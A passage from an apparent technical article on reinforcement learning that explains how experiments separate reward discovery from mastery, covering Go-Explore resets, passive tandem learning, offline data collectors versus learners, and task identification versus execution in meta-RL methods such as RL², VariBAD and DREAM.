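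That last figure is probably too high. If the chance of finding a solution had stayed constant, the successful searches would have averaged about 520 million frames, but they averaged 640 million (95% interval 567 to 711 million). Solutions therefore became more likely as the search went on, as expected of a program that builds on an archive.

Robustification succeeded in only 40% of attempts with a single demonstration, but in all five runs with ten demonstrations from different searches. A run with ten counted as successful once the starting point for any one demonstration had moved back to the beginning. If each demonstration had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 99.4% of the time, so the result does not show that the network learned more from each demonstration.

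The five successes also leave out the frames used by failed searches. With those included, each successful demonstration took about 2.1 billion frames of search, so the ten demonstrations behind one trained policy took about 21 billion. Robustification, the training stage, took 4.35 billion frames on average. A single search therefore uses fewer frames than training, but all the searches for one policy used nearly five times as many.

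In another experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues defined places by the character's position, room, level and keys. All 50 searches then completed the first level, after an average of 58 million frames. The better information about places made discovery at least eleven times faster. Robustification still took about 4.6 billion frames, though the new demonstrations went much further into the game. This was about the same as before because the network's input was still only the screen.

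In Pitfall, given similar information, the search visited all 255 rooms and discovered routes averaging 70,264 points, but robustification, the mastery step, failed on the full-length routes. Robustification worked on routes cut to half the maximum length, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, more than any of the shortened demonstrations scored.

### What the later version adds

*Nature* published a revised version in 2021. Its preprint, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), covers 11 difficult Atari games. The scores for five of them were:

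| Game | Best route found by a search | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The search scores are averages over 50 searches of a deterministic game, while the policies played with sticky actions. Each policy also learned from ten demonstrations and could follow the best one, which partly explains the gains on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Gravitar and Venture, the policies scored well below the searches, so more searching alone might not have helped.

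The revised training also mixed in episodes from the normal start. Like probe trials, these show how well the agent performs the whole task while most of its practice starts elsewhere. The agent also learns from these episodes, which it doesn't do from probe trials.

Ecoffet and colleagues then tried a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO never received a reward in 20 training runs of a billion frames each. Go-Explore found a successful route in all 200 searches, each only 20 million frames long. Robustification then succeeded in 198 of the 200 cases, though it could take more than a billion frames. As in Mhammedi and Cohan's experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, using saved states meant that discovery needed less experience than robustification.

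PPO with an exploration bonus also failed to find the reward, for a more complicated reason. In all 20 runs the researchers examined, the arm closed both fingers on the object at least once. In 18 of them, it did so less than a tenth as often as it merely touched the object. The arm had discovered how to grip the object but couldn't do it reliably enough to discover the reward for getting it to the shelf.

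A variant of Go-Explore that doesn't use resets gives further evidence that skill aids discovery. It trains a policy to return to places in the archive and sometimes uses that policy to explore from there. At the start of training, the policy found new places no faster than random actions did, but over all of training it found about four times as many.

*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar method, in which an agent follows its own stored routes without resets. In a maze with small rewards nearby and a large one far away, PPO with an exploration bonus occasionally scored about 8.5, the best result, but averaged only 4. The agent that followed stored routes averaged about 8.5. The PPO agent had found the large reward but could not return to it reliably.

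### What else a reset changes

Starting near the reward makes the reward easier to find and also simplifies *credit assignment*, which is working out which earlier actions earned it. Many algorithms discount later rewards, often by 1% per step. At that rate, a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value, and one ten steps away counts for 90%. An agent that learns from the nearer start may therefore have benefited from the shorter delay as well as the shorter search.

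An experimenter could separate the effect of the search from the effect of the delay by starting the agent near the key but withholding the points for as long as the normal route takes. If the agent still learned quickly, the search would have been the main obstacle. If it learned slowly, the delay would be at least part of the reason.

Resets that move steadily backwards also form a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, in which the agent practises each part of the route before the part that leads to it. Demonstrations can also reveal part of the solution, even if the agent never copies an action, because a saved state can place it past an obstacle with the right key in hand. Giving a language model the first half of a worked answer has the same effect.

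Resets can also make learning harder. An agent that starts in the middle of Pitfall has no memory of the rooms it would have passed through, and some of the game's rooms look alike but require different actions. Ecoffet and colleagues think this may be why the full-length routes failed.

They also warn of a "busy-highway problem". A search that can save its progress between cars will eventually find a lucky way across a motorway and choose it over a longer route across a bridge. No policy could repeat the crossing safely when the traffic changes, so the search has discovered the reward by a route that cannot be mastered. The failure of training is then little evidence of how hard the bridge route would have been to learn.

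### Comparing four ways to train

To tell these effects apart, an experimenter could train the same network in four ways:

- with every episode starting at the normal beginning
- with starts at random points along a demonstration
- with starts that move backwards from its end
- by imitation of the demonstration alone, without rewards or resets

Each group should have several runs and the same training budget. The experimenter should log first rewards and test frozen policies from both the normal start and a start near the reward. The results would suggest different explanations:

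| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The normal-start group learns as fast as the reset groups | Discovery was not the main obstacle |
| Both reset groups learn, but the normal-start group never finds the reward | Reaching the reward was a major obstacle, and the order of the starts matters little |
| Only the backward-moving starts work | Contact with the reward is not enough, and the agent needs to build up the task in stages |
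| Imitation alone works | The demonstration teaches enough skill to explain success without any search |
| The reset groups succeed near the reward but fail from the normal start | They have mastered the end of the task but not the way there |
| All groups fail, even near the reward | The agent has another problem, such as not seeing what matters or not learning from its rewards |

When imitation learning fails, the failure is hard to interpret because imitation often needs many good demonstrations. Learning from another agent's recorded data has its own difficulties.

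Resnick and colleagues came close to this comparison by training PPO on 100 mazes of 24 × 24 squares, with demonstrations that took the shortest route or one 5 or 10 steps longer. The agent learned nothing useful from the normal start. It came within five steps of the shortest route on 91% to 98% of the mazes when it started at random points along the demonstration, and on 94% to 100% when the starting point moved backward along it. Moving the starting point backward made learning faster but was not essential.

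Learners trained only by imitation also reproduced the demonstrations perfectly. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to solve these mazes without any rewards, so discovering the reward cannot fully explain the reset groups' success. But the imitation learners did not improve on the demonstrations, whereas the reset groups found the shortest route on 37% to 54% of the mazes where the demonstration was longer than necessary.

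The order of the starting points mattered much more in Pommerman, a four-player game in which players try to blow each other up. The agent received +1 for winning and −1 for losing. When the demonstrations followed the winner, agents whose starting points moved backward from the end learned to beat strong opponents, while agents with random starts or the normal start learned almost nothing. Some random starts are near a win, so encountering the reward was apparently not enough.

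In a simplified calculation by Resnick and colleagues, the training time for a goal M steps away grows exponentially with M from the normal start, roughly as M³ with random starts, and roughly as M² with starts that move backward from the goal. Random starts remove the exponential search, but they waste many episodes on positions the agent has already mastered or cannot yet handle.

Salimans and Chen found that the order of starting points was vital on Montezuma's Revenge. They also found that a fixed timetable, like the one in *Backplay*, did not work well enough there, and that the starting point should move only when the agent is ready.

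Demonstrations can hinder learning if they follow a poor route. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which the demonstrator takes a long detour past a shortcut near the start. An agent that spends most of its early training on the detour may be less likely to find the shortcut than one that always begins at the normal start. If the normal start varies widely, a single demonstration may also cover too few of the situations the agent will face.

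### Resets in recent robotics

*DiscoDemo* (2026) moves reset points backward through 20 robot demonstrations at once. Each demonstration has its own reset point, which moves earlier when at least nine of the last ten episodes from that point succeed. Once the robot has succeeded from the beginning of half the demonstrations, all training switches to the task's normal starts.

This threshold is much stricter than Salimans and Chen's 20%, but ten episodes are a small sample. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time has a 15% chance of passing on any given set of ten, and it can try many times. The final stage is therefore a useful safeguard, because it trains the robot on the whole task from normal starts.

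In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm without demonstrations or a planned order of starting states. Throughout training, their method, OmniReset, picks starts at random from thousands of states in which the arm is reaching towards an object, close to it, holding it, or near the goal. The arm still learned the task backwards, succeeding first from states near the goal and later from the normal start. A backward order can therefore emerge without a schedule, because the agent can only learn from starts where it sometimes succeeds.

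The researchers compared OmniReset with three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. One imitated them while training from the normal start, another started at random points along them and earned a bonus for following them, and the third chose starting points according to the robot's success. On the harder versions of the tasks, these methods learned to finish from near the goal but struggled from the normal start. Their scores were low even though they had found the reward.

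OmniReset itself showed the same pattern when the researchers ran fewer simulations in parallel. On a task of screwing in a table leg, the arm still made progress when it started near the goal, but not from the normal start. The resets were the same, so the extra experience per update in the larger runs must have helped the arm extend its skill backwards from the goal.

With full-scale training, the simulated arm succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in the table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer. On a real robot, policies that used camera images succeeded in 85%, 56% and 15% of attempts at the same tasks. The arm also earned rewards for approaching the object and for moving it closer to the goal, so these were not pure tests of sparse reward.

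## Training a second learner on the same experience

A reset makes the reward easier to reach, but it also changes what the agent practises. An experimenter can instead leave the task unchanged, let one learner play from the normal start, and train a second on a recording of the first learner's states, actions and rewards. If the recording contains rewards, the second learner doesn't have to find them, so if it still can't learn to act well, discovery was not its only problem. For instance, an experimenter could train DQN on recordings of the A2C runs that found the reward in DeepSea and still failed.

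### Tandem learning

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) bases its design on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement, and only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

In *tandem learning*, an active agent plays the game and a passive agent trains on the active agent's data. Both agents used Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, with the same network design. They trained on the same batches in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Training lasted 200 rounds of a million steps each, and the researchers tested both agents after each round.

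Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for its partner. The researchers studied four games in detail. Pong and Breakout are easy for such agents, and Seaquest and Space Invaders are harder. The passive agent did learn adequately in Pong, probably because the game has only three actions and the choice between them often hardly matters.

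After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded states, on average over the 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and differed more for the others. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) had already reported that the passive agent did worse in every trial with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control.

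Suppose, for example, that a game has four actions and the active agent acts at random 1% of the time. In a state it visits 400 times, it tries each of the three lower-rated actions about once. If the passive agent's network overrates one of those actions, the passive agent will choose it in tests, but the results never enter its training data. An active agent with the same error would try the action, get a poor result and correct its estimate.

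The *forked* version also removes the difference in starting weights. The researchers train an agent normally for a while, then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the data from that play. The copy starts out as skilled as the original, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. It declined more slowly when it trained on the original's last million stored steps instead of new play. The copies had already found the rewards and learned to earn them, but they lost the skill while training on successful play.

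### Why the passive agent fails

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three explanations. One was *bootstrapping*, in which an agent updates the value of an action using its own estimate of what will follow, so errors can compound. The researchers replaced the passive agent's estimates with the active agent's in these updates. This stopped the passive agent from overrating actions relative to the active agent, but it closed only a small part of the performance gap. In a forked experiment without bootstrapping, the copy learned to predict the returns in the recorded play accurately, but its performance still collapsed when it used those predictions to choose actions.

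Another explanation was that the data contained too few examples of actions the active agent rarely chose. When the active agent acted at random more often, the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's. Sticky actions made no substantial difference, presumably because they add randomness to the game without making the agent choose new actions. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past experience mostly delayed its decline.

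The last explanation was that the network generalises badly from such data. Extra training on each batch made the passive agent worse, so undertraining alone did not explain the gap. On small control tasks, wider networks mostly reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. When the passive agent used the active agent's network and trained only the final layer, it performed as well as the active agent. This evidence is indirect, because the shared layers also gave the passive agent features that the active agent had learned by acting.

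The researchers concluded that the main cause was a combination of narrow data and poor generalisation, with bootstrapping making it worse.

### Letting the passive agent gather some of its own data

In another test, both agents played, and the passive agent learned from a mixture of its own data and its partner's. The gap shrank greatly when 10% to 20% of the mixture was the passive agent's own data, and disappeared at 50%.

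A passive agent can still do much worse than its partner when it plays 10% of the episodes itself. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found this across 55 Atari games in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, where both agents trained on the same shared data. They also trained groups of ten agents that pooled their experience, a common way to explore more widely. In most games, the individual members did worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data. When one member makes a discovery, the whole group gets the data, but the others may not be able to learn the skill from it.

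Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found similar failures with the world-model agent DreamerV3. In a maze with a single goal, the active agent learned to reach the goal, but passive agents trained on its data did not. Adding 10% self-collected data was generally enough to bring passive agents up to the active agent's level across the study's 31 tasks. Another version of the passive agent collected data only when its world model predicted its own test episodes much less accurately than the recorded ones. It needed 5.7% on average, not counting the test episodes.

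An agent that gathers some of its own data no longer tests mastery alone, because it may find rewards that its partner missed. The experimenter should log those rewards separately.

### What success and failure show

If a learner fails alone but succeeds when trained on another agent's recording, its own experience was the obstacle. The learner may still have found the reward, but only two or three times, while a skilled agent's recording may contain thousands of successes. Cutting off the recording soon after the first few rewards would make the test more specific to discovery.

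Failure on a rewarded recording is harder to interpret. It shows that rewards in the data were not enough, but the learner might have mastered the task if it could have acted and corrected its mistakes. A useful control is to take the algorithm that made the recording and train a fresh copy of it on the same recording. If the copy also fails, passive learning may be the problem. If the copy succeeds, the second learner is worse at using this recording, though it might still do well when it can act.

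Broader data makes passive learning less of a problem. Chen and colleagues had an agent explore without pursuing the task, while a separate policy learned the task from its data. Passive agents trained on the same data generally did better than that policy. On two hard tasks, however, data from pure exploration led to much lower scores than data from an agent pursuing the task, probably because much of the exploration data was irrelevant. Passive learners also did worse with recordings of only the later, more expert half of an agent's training than with the full recording.

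### Gathering data before there is a reward

The reverse design starts with an agent that explores without task reward, usually pursuing an exploration bonus instead. What the test measures depends on what the experimenter then passes to the second learner.

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent explores for up to 2 million steps without the task's reward, then keeps its trained networks and has 100,000 steps to learn a task with the reward. The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score of an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer exploration either did not improve the later learning or made it worse. The agent still has to find the reward and learn from it in the second phase, so its score again mixes discovery with mastery.

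*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduces ExORL, which passes the data to the second learner instead. The experimenter records the exploration, calculates the reward each step would have earned in a given task, and trains a learner on the labelled data without further play. The same recording can serve many tasks, and for each one the experimenter can look up when the explorer first reached the goal. This discovery time can't depend on how well the explorer learns from the task's reward, because the explorer never receives that reward.

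This requires a reward that the experimenter can calculate from the recorded steps, which is not always possible.

With the learner held fixed, differences in the final score reflect differences in the data. Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained one algorithm on recordings of 5 million steps from different explorers. The maximum score on these tasks is about 1,000:

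| Task | Random actions | Best explorer without task reward | Agent pursuing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 978 | 986 |
| The same, with sparser reward | 0 | 965 | 975 |
| Walk | 147 | 456 | 980 |

Random data was nearly enough for the ordinary ball task but useless for the sparse version, where success depended almost entirely on curiosity-driven exploration. On the walking task, the learner scored 980 with suitable data, so its low scores with the other recordings must be due to what those recordings contained or lacked.

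More recent studies use the same approach. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) labelled each recording once for every possible goal position. The learner reached far more of these goals when trained on data from several agents exploring in parallel than on data from a single explorer or from random actions. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) scored exploration methods for robot navigation by how varied their data was and how well policies trained on it performed. With the paper's own exploration method, success rose steadily as the recording grew from one hour to three.

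### Crossing collectors with learners

A ranking of explorers may depend on the learner used to test them. Yarats and colleagues tested five learners on data collected in nine ways. TD3, a standard algorithm designed to gather its own data, usually did best on exploratory data. TD3+BC, a variant that also imitates the recorded actions, did best on data from an agent pursuing the task, since imitation helps when the recorded actions are good but hinders learning when they are aimless.

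Two collectors and two learners are enough to measure this kind of dependence. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) reports suitable results from a row of connected rooms. The collectors are CIC, which learns a set of distinct behaviours, and ROVER, which learns a policy that spreads its visits widely. The learners are DDPG and CQL, which is cautious about actions that are rare in the data.

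The agent loses a point per step, and an episode ends after 300 steps, so a score of −300 means that it never reached the goal. With the goal in room 5, DDPG averaged −143.4 on CIC's data. Four runs at −26 and three at −300 give exactly that average. Their standard deviation is 146.5, which matches the published figure for the spread, although the paper labels it a standard error. The other averages convert into numbers of successful runs in the same way:

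| Learner | Room 4, CIC data | Room 4, ROVER data | Room 5, CIC data | Room 5, ROVER data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| DDPG | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Each room gives a two-by-two table. Let y be the success rate, with C and D for the learners CQL and DDPG, and 1 and 2 for the collectors CIC and ROVER. Then

collector effect = ½[(y_C2 − y_C1) + (y_D2 − y_D1)]

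learner effect = ½[(y_C1 − y_D1) + (y_C2 − y_D2)]

interaction = (y_C2 − y_C1) − (y_D2 − y_D1)

The collector effect is the average gain from switching from CIC's data to ROVER's, and the learner effect is the average gain from switching from DDPG to CQL. The interaction is how much more CQL gains from ROVER's data than DDPG does. In percentage points, the results are:

| | Goal in room 4 | Goal in room 5 |
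|---|---|---|
| Collector effect | −7 | 36 |
| Learner effect | 36 | 7 |
| Interaction | 14 | 129 |

For room 4, the choice of learner matters most. For room 5, the effect of the data depends so heavily on the learner that neither factor's average effect is a useful guide. CQL had no successes with CIC's data and seven with ROVER's, while DDPG had two fewer with ROVER's data than with CIC's. That small drop could easily be chance, but DDPG clearly did not benefit from ROVER's data the way CQL did.

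DDPG learned to reach the goal from CIC's room 5 data in four runs, so the data almost certainly contained the goal. Someone who tested the data only with CQL might have concluded that CIC had never found it. Pratticò and colleagues explain that both collectors reached the distant rooms, but CIC spread its visits more evenly, which suits DDPG. ROVER repeated the early parts of routes more often, which gives CQL the well-supported paths it needs.

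A learner's score is therefore an imperfect measure of the data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranked ExORL recordings by TD3's score because it lacked an unambiguous measure of quality, and acknowledged that this was imperfect. Counting how often the agent reaches the goal in each recording would measure discovery without involving a learner.

An experimenter comparing collection methods should also make several independent recordings with each method and train every learner on all of them. Pratticò and colleagues describe collecting a fixed dataset with each method. If all seven runs in a cell used the same recording, the differences between them show how much the learner's results vary but not how much the collector's do.

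The learner effect also depends on how carefully the experimenter tunes each algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten algorithms trained on up to 114 fixed datasets and finds that none dominated. Tuning often changed the rankings. On 49 datasets, for example, IQL ranked below BCQ with settings based on the algorithms' original papers, but above it after tuning. If only one learner in a two-by-two table were tuned, the benefit of tuning would look like an effect of the algorithm.

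## Separating task identification from task execution in meta-reinforcement learning

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Even after training, it can face the problems of discovery and mastery again with each new task. For example, a robot that has cooked in a hundred kitchens still has to find the ingredients in the next one.

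Meta-reinforcement learning has two loops. In the outer loop, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's network over a long series of tasks. In the inner loop, the agent gets a few episodes on one task, together called a *trial*, without being told which task it is. In the methods described here, the network's weights stay fixed during a trial, so the agent adapts only through what it remembers.

Each loop has its own learning curve. The outer curve often plots a trial's total return against the amount of training, so each point is the sum of a short inner curve. That sum reflects both how much return the agent loses while identifying the task and how well it performs the task.

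### One rewarded door among eight

Suppose a room has eight doors. One opens onto a narrow path of 100 steps that leads to a reward of 1, and the others open onto a wall. The right door changes from trial to trial but stays the same for all eight episodes of a trial. The agent opens one door per episode, and the episode ends when it hits a wall, falls off the path or reaches the reward.

One agent, the finder, never opens a wrong door twice and always returns to the right one once it has found it. It is equally likely to find that door in any of the eight episodes, so it opens it in 4.5 episodes on average, but it completes the path only 20% of the time. Another agent, the walker, completes the path 90% of the time but picks a door at random in every episode, so it opens the right one once per trial on average.

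The finder's total return is 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the walker's is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. On an outer learning curve, the two agents would look identical, at 0.9 out of a possible 8.

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, describe two ways researchers score such agents. Some add up the rewards during the adaptation episodes, and others measure the reward in new episodes afterwards. The second method would break the tie in favour of the finder, which by then has identified the door and earns 0.2 per episode, while the walker still earns 0.11. A reader might conclude that the finder was better at the whole task, although it falls off the path four times out of five.

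### Four separate measures

Return by episode is the easiest measure to add, because the experimenter already has the data. The finder's return rises steadily from 0.025 in the first episode to 0.2 in the eighth. The walker's stays at 0.11, which shows that it gains nothing from experience within a trial.

The accuracy of the inferred task measures identification more directly. Some agents compute a *belief*, which gives each possible task a probability. The experimenter can record the probability of the true task, or its negative logarithm, after every step and compare it with the value for a perfect reasoner given the same evidence. The comparison is necessary because the agent may not have seen enough to identify the task. After three wrong doors, even a perfect reasoner gives the right door a probability of only 1/5. If the agent's belief matches the perfect reasoner's but stays uncertain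 for a long time, the agent is exploring badly. If its belief is less accurate than the evidence allows, it is drawing poor conclusions from what it has seen.

An experimenter can measure execution by telling the agent the true task and recording its return. Under this test, the finder earns 1.6 over eight episodes and the walker earns 7.2. In puzzle games without instructions, the experimenter can do the same by telling the player the goal.

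The remaining measure is the agent's return when a fixed explorer supplies the evidence. A script could open all eight doors before the trial and put the record into the walker's memory. If the walker's return then rose to 7.2, it could use evidence but had failed to gather or remember it. A return that stayed at 0.9 would mean that the walker could not use the evidence even with all of it in memory. The record should resemble what the agent saw in training, because an agent can misread unfamiliar data for reasons that have little to do with the task.

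### Splitting the shortfall

Let R* be the best possible return for an agent that knows the task, R_told the agent's own return when the experimenter tells it the task, and R its ordinary return. Then

R* − R = (R* − R_told) + (R_told − R)

The first bracket is the shortfall from execution, and the second is the shortfall from identification. Both agents fall short by 7.1. The finder loses 6.4 to execution and 0.7 to identification, while the walker loses 0.8 to execution and 6.3 to identification.

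Some of the identification part is unavoidable, because even a perfect agent has to open doors until it finds the right one. An agent that walked flawlessly and searched as well as possible would earn 4.5, not 8. The finder already searches as well as possible, so all of its 0.7 is unavoidable. With the same search, the walker would earn 4.5 × 0.9 = 4.05, so half of its 6.3 is avoidable.

The split also depends on which fault the experimenter removes first. Let q be the share of episodes that the agent spends at the right door, and w its chance of completing the path. Its return is 8qw, and the shortfall is

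8(1 − qw) = 8(1 − w) + 8(1 − q) − 8(1 − w)(1 − q)

The last term, the interaction, covers episodes in which the agent opened a wrong door but would have fallen off the path behind the right one anyway. If the experimenter first tells the agent which door is right, these episodes count as execution losses. If the agent instead chooses the door and a flawless script does the walking, they count as identification losses.

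| | Finder | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent the door first: execution part | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Tell the agent the door first: identification part | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Replace its walking first: execution part | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Replace its walking first: identification part | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Interaction | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The order changes the conclusion for the finder, since execution accounts for nine-tenths of its shortfall in one order and half in the other. An engineer deciding what to fix can avoid choosing an order by comparing how much each repair would add on its own. Perfect walking would raise the finder's return by 3.6, and knowing the door would raise it by 0.7.

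The interaction disappears only if the agent is perfect at one of the two jobs, and it is harder to calculate when one skill affects the other. Suppose that all eight doors open onto identical paths and only the far end shows whether there is a reward. The finder learns about a door only when it completes the path. If it retries each door until it completes the path once, it needs 22.5 walks on average to find the reward. An equally systematic agent with the walker's skill needs 5. Here q depends on w, and poor walking causes much of the apparent weakness in identification.

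### Scoring RL² and VariBAD by episode

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built the agent from a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At every step the network receives the new observation, its last action, the reward and an end-of-episode signal. The internal state carries over between episodes of the same trial and resets before the next trial. The outer loop adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per trial. The agent has no separate rule for when to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore is implicit, because an agent that learns about its task quickly collects more reward in later episodes.

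Duan and colleagues tested RL² in small mazes with a hidden target that stayed in place throughout each trial. In 1,000 new mazes, the agent's successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it had remembered something useful from the first. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.04 per step, those routes are worth about −1.1 and −0.6. Their sum, −1.7, does not show the improvement.

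The 39.1 steps still include some failures of identification, because the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again. They may also include inefficient walking. Duan and colleagues did not test an agent that knew the target's position, so it is unknown how much each contributed. The figures also come from the best of several runs, which differed greatly.

The RL² experiments also included *bandit* problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, or *arms*, that pay out with different unknown probabilities. Pulling an arm takes no skill, so nearly all the lost reward comes from having to identify the best arm. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 on average, while the Gittins index, a method close to the theoretical optimum, earned 463.7. The payout probabilities were uniformly random between 0 and 1, so the best of 50 averages 50/51, and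 an agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 490. About 26 of RL²'s shortfall of 51 was therefore practically unavoidable, and the remaining 25 was the gap between RL² and the Gittins index.

To find the cause of the avoidable part, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a good search strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find one.

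*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses one network to turn the agent's experience into an explicit belief, which is a probability distribution over a compact description of the task. This network is trained so that a second network can use the belief to predict states and rewards, including future ones. The policy receives the current state and the belief, so it can act differently when the task is uncertain.

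Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, plotting its return in each of six episodes against that of three hand-built strategies. An informed strategy was given the goal. A *Bayes-optimal* strategy searched as well as possible without being given it. The third used *posterior sampling*, in which the agent guesses a goal from its current belief, goes straight there and guesses again if it is wrong. The Bayes-optimal strategy matched the informed strategy's return from the second episode, VariBAD did so from the third, and posterior sampling did so only by the sixth. Since VariBAD eventually matched the informed strategy, its lower early returns came from having to identify the goal, not from poor execution.

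In simulated running tasks, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the hand-built informed strategy with a trained agent that was told the task. An agent called PEARL, which works much like posterior sampling, slightly outscored it in later episodes despite not being told the task. The researchers think this is probably because PEARL used a stronger learning algorithm. A separately trained agent that knows the task is therefore not a strict upper limit, and using its score as R_told can make the identification part negative. Supplying the task to the agent under test is safer, if its network has an input for it.

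### Checking what the agent believes

Humplik and colleagues trained a separate belief network directly to predict details of the task, such as the position of the goal, from the agent's experience. The designer of the training tasks knows these details, so they can serve as the correct answers during training. The agent does not need them at test time. The policy receives the values in the belief network's second-to-last layer, which hold more information than the final prediction, but the policy's rewards do not alter the belief network. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this kind of *task inference* as an attempt to turn the problem into the easier one of performing many known tasks.

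The hardest test was Numpad, in which a rolling robot has to touch tiles on a 3 × 3 grid in a hidden order. It earns a reward each time it gets further through the sequence than it has before. Humplik and colleagues plotted the probability that the agent gave to the true sequence, which rose quickly each time the robot found a new tile. The agent's belief also reflected the rules of the game. Once the robot knew the first two tiles, it expected the third to be next to the second.

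During training, the robot sometimes saw part of the sequence at the start of an episode. These hints helped it learn to roll from tile to tile before it could work out a whole sequence by itself. It got no hints during tests. Telling an agent part of the task can therefore help train execution as well as measure it.

### How DREAM separates learning to explore from learning to execute

Agents such as RL² learn to explore and to execute the task from the same final reward. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, point out that this creates a circular dependence. A robot cook benefits from searching the fridges for ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can learn to cook only after finding them. Early in training it can do neither, so a good search still leads to a bad meal,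 and the robot learns from the low reward not to search that way again.

Their method, DREAM, gives each job its own objective. Every training problem has an identity number μ, which need not describe the problem in any way. The *execution policy* (Liu and colleagues call it the exploitation policy) receives a code z computed from μ, and DREAM trains both the policy and the code to maximise

expected return − λ I(z; μ)

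where I(z; μ) is the amount of information that z contains about μ, and λ sets the price of that information. The code therefore keeps the contents of the fridges, which affect the return, and drops the colour of the walls. The robot can learn to cook in this way before it has learned to search.

A separate exploration policy learns to recover the same code from experience. A decoder q estimates z from the steps so far, τ. For each step, the exploration policy earns

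log q(z | τ after the step) − log q(z | τ before the step) − c

averaged over the random variation in z. The first two terms measure how much the step improved the decoder's estimate, and c is a small cost that discourages wasted steps. In the room with eight doors, opening a door would earn a reward for the information it gave, whether or not the agent could walk the path. In a new problem, where μ is of no use, the exploration policy plays one episode and the decoder passes its estimate of z to the execution policy.

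Liu and colleagues calculated how much training this can save in a simple case. Exactly one of several actions in the exploration episode reveals the problem, and exactly one action in the next episode earns a reward, with the rewarded action depending on the problem. Suppose there are eight actions and eight problems, and the agent acts at random while it learns. RL² can learn the revealing action's value only from trials in which the agent happens to choose both that action and the rewarded one, and it needs such a trial for each of the eight problems. Any particular problem occurs with both correct choices in 1 of 512 trials, so collecting all eight takes about 1,400 trials on average. DREAM needs only a few dozen, because the decoder can credit the revealing action without any reward.

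If each episode instead requires a sequence of H actions, with A choices at each step, there are N = Aᴴ possible sequences. Liu and colleagues assume there are also N problems. The required number of trials then grows at least as fast as N³ log N for RL² and at most as fast as N log N for DREAM. These bounds apply to a learner that stores a separate value for every case. A neural network can generalise from one problem to another, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

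The experiments used four tasks, with three runs per method. In one, coloured buses led to different places in each problem, and grey buses were a distraction. DREAM rode three of the four coloured buses, inferred where the last one went and ignored the grey ones. Without the penalty on information, it wasted its exploration episode on grey buses. In another task, DREAM learned to read a map. RL² (in a version adapted for exploration) and IMPORT earned no more reward on either task than an agent that didn't explore.

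The cooking task gives the clearest separate measurement of identification and execution. IMPORT can act on either the problem's identity or its own experience. It cooked successfully when given the identity and failed when given only its experience, so its failure came from identification. DREAM came close to the best possible return, including on the one problem held out of training, although a single problem is weak evidence of generalisation. Having the identity numbers during training does not by itself explain DREAM's success, because IMPORT had them too and failed.

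For PEARL, Liu and colleagues instead calculated the reward it would earn with perfect execution and perfect beliefs. That reward still fell short, so the exploration strategy was at fault. PEARL explores by heading for a guessed goal, so it rides one bus at a time and never detours to read the map.

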